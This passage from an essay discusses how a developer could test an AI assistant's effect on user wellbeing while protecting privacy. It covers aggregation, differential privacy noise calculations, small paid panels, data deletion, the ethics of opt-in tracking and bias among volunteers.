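The test for inflation compares averages, so the developer doesn't need to see any individual's data. Each phone can add a random number to its user's score before sending it, with the numbers chosen to sum to zero across the group. The developer can then calculate the group's total and average without learning any individual score.

*WELD* (2025), a dataset of emotions in a small workplace team, includes a simulated attack on the team's daily mood averages. The attacker knew these averages and when one person had been present, and tried to pick out that person's record. The attack succeeded 6.4% of the time, no better than chance. This is reassuring, but the test covered only one team and one kind of attack.

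Averages can still reveal one person's answer when the group changes. If 11 users average 6.0 and the remaining 10 average 6.3 after one leaves, the person who left must have answered 3, because the total fell from 66 to 63. Averages also don't show who has stopped supplying data, so the developer would need separate counts and earlier averages for the people who dropped out.

#### Adding noise

A developer can prevent this kind of subtraction by adding a random error to each published average. Differential privacy, a formal version of this idea, requires that changing one person's data alter the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and with ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7.

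One person can move the average of n ratings on a 0 to 10 scale by at most 10/n. A standard method therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of

√2 × 10 / (n × ε)

With 392 rated users per group and ε = 1, the noise added to each group's mean has a standard deviation of 0.036 points, or 0.018 standard deviations of the ratings if that standard deviation is 2 points. The chance variation in the difference between the groups rises only from 0.071 to 0.076 standard deviations of the ratings, so the protection reduces precision very little.

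The more averages the developer publishes about the same people, the more noise each one needs to keep the total ε at 1. If the developer publishes ten, each needs ten times as much noise as a single average would. The noise in one comparison between groups then has a standard deviation of about 0.26, which is larger than the gain of 0.20 that the test is meant to detect.

Users who don't trust the developer may want their phones to add the noise before sending anything. The noise must then hide each answer completely instead of just one person's effect on an average, so the test would need about 51 times as many people, or roughly 20,000 rated users per group.

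Noise can also protect data that a developer shares with outside researchers. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) uses differential privacy to create synthetic behavioral health records for public release. Outside checks are valuable when the developer has an interest in the result. Researchers could use synthetic records to repeat the developer's analysis, but not to check whether the developer collected the original data properly.

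#### Small paid panels and short retention

A test needs hundreds or thousands of informants rather than millions, so the developer could recruit a paid panel and leave everyone else alone. The developer can explain the study properly to panel members, and their informants can give their own consent and receive their own payment. But payment puts more pressure on people who need the money, and people who know they are being watched may walk more or complain less. The assistant also must not be able to tell who is on the panel.

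Deleting data early limits what anyone can steal or demand later. The developer has to keep the ratings from before an update until the test is over, perhaps two or three months, but can delete raw sensor data within days. After deletion, nobody can recheck the result if doubts arise, for instance when a wave of separations follows an update that seemed to improve marriages.

Data is also harder to delete once an assistant has used it. OpenAI deletes synced health data within 30 days after a user disconnects the source, but anything already quoted in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation.

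### Volunteers and surveillance

The best argument for opt-in tracking is that some users would want it. Someone who worries about relying too much on a chatbot might be glad if a friend or a wristband could show that things were getting worse. In focus groups that a psychologist described to NPR, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts said it would help to choose a trusted contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. A company that trains an assistant to influence wellbeing also has some duty to find out whether the assistant does harm, and asking volunteers is more respectful than searching everyone's records.

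The objection is that voluntary tracking doesn't stay voluntary. Discovery's Vitality program already exchanges rewards for exercise data, and Na and colleagues give the example of an employer that misuses activity data it collected in return for cheaper health insurance. Once most people with good records share them, refusing starts to suggest a bad one. Tracking may also change relationships. A man who knows that his sister will be asked about him may stop telling her when he is unhappy, and she may feel she is watching him for a company.

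This is a strong objection to tracking all users, or to requiring tracking for the proposed opt-in wellbeing mode. It is weaker against a panel of a few thousand people whose data the developer deletes after each test, provided that people can refuse without penalty and no insurer or employer ever receives the results. The developer should also count the intrusion as a drawback of rewarding self-reports, since there would be much less need to check them without that reward.

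Relying on volunteers also skews the evidence. Suppose 20% of users opt in, and an update raises their wellbeing by 0.20 standard deviations but lowers everyone else's by 0.05. The average effect across all users is zero:

0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = 0

A test on the volunteers would still show a gain of 0.20. Randomly assigning them to the old or new version wouldn't help, because it makes the two groups comparable with each other but not with the people who refused.

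People who refuse probably differ systematically from those who agree. Lonely users have fewer people to name as informants, and users with controlling partners have good reason to decline. A psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others, and that those who have never told anyone about such thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact.

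A developer can reduce the skew by inviting a random sample of users and offering some of them more money, then checking whether those who join only for the higher payment respond differently to the update. It can also give more weight to volunteers who resemble the people who refused. But weighting corrects only for differences that the developer has recorded, and collecting more data about people who declined to be tracked would undermine their refusal.
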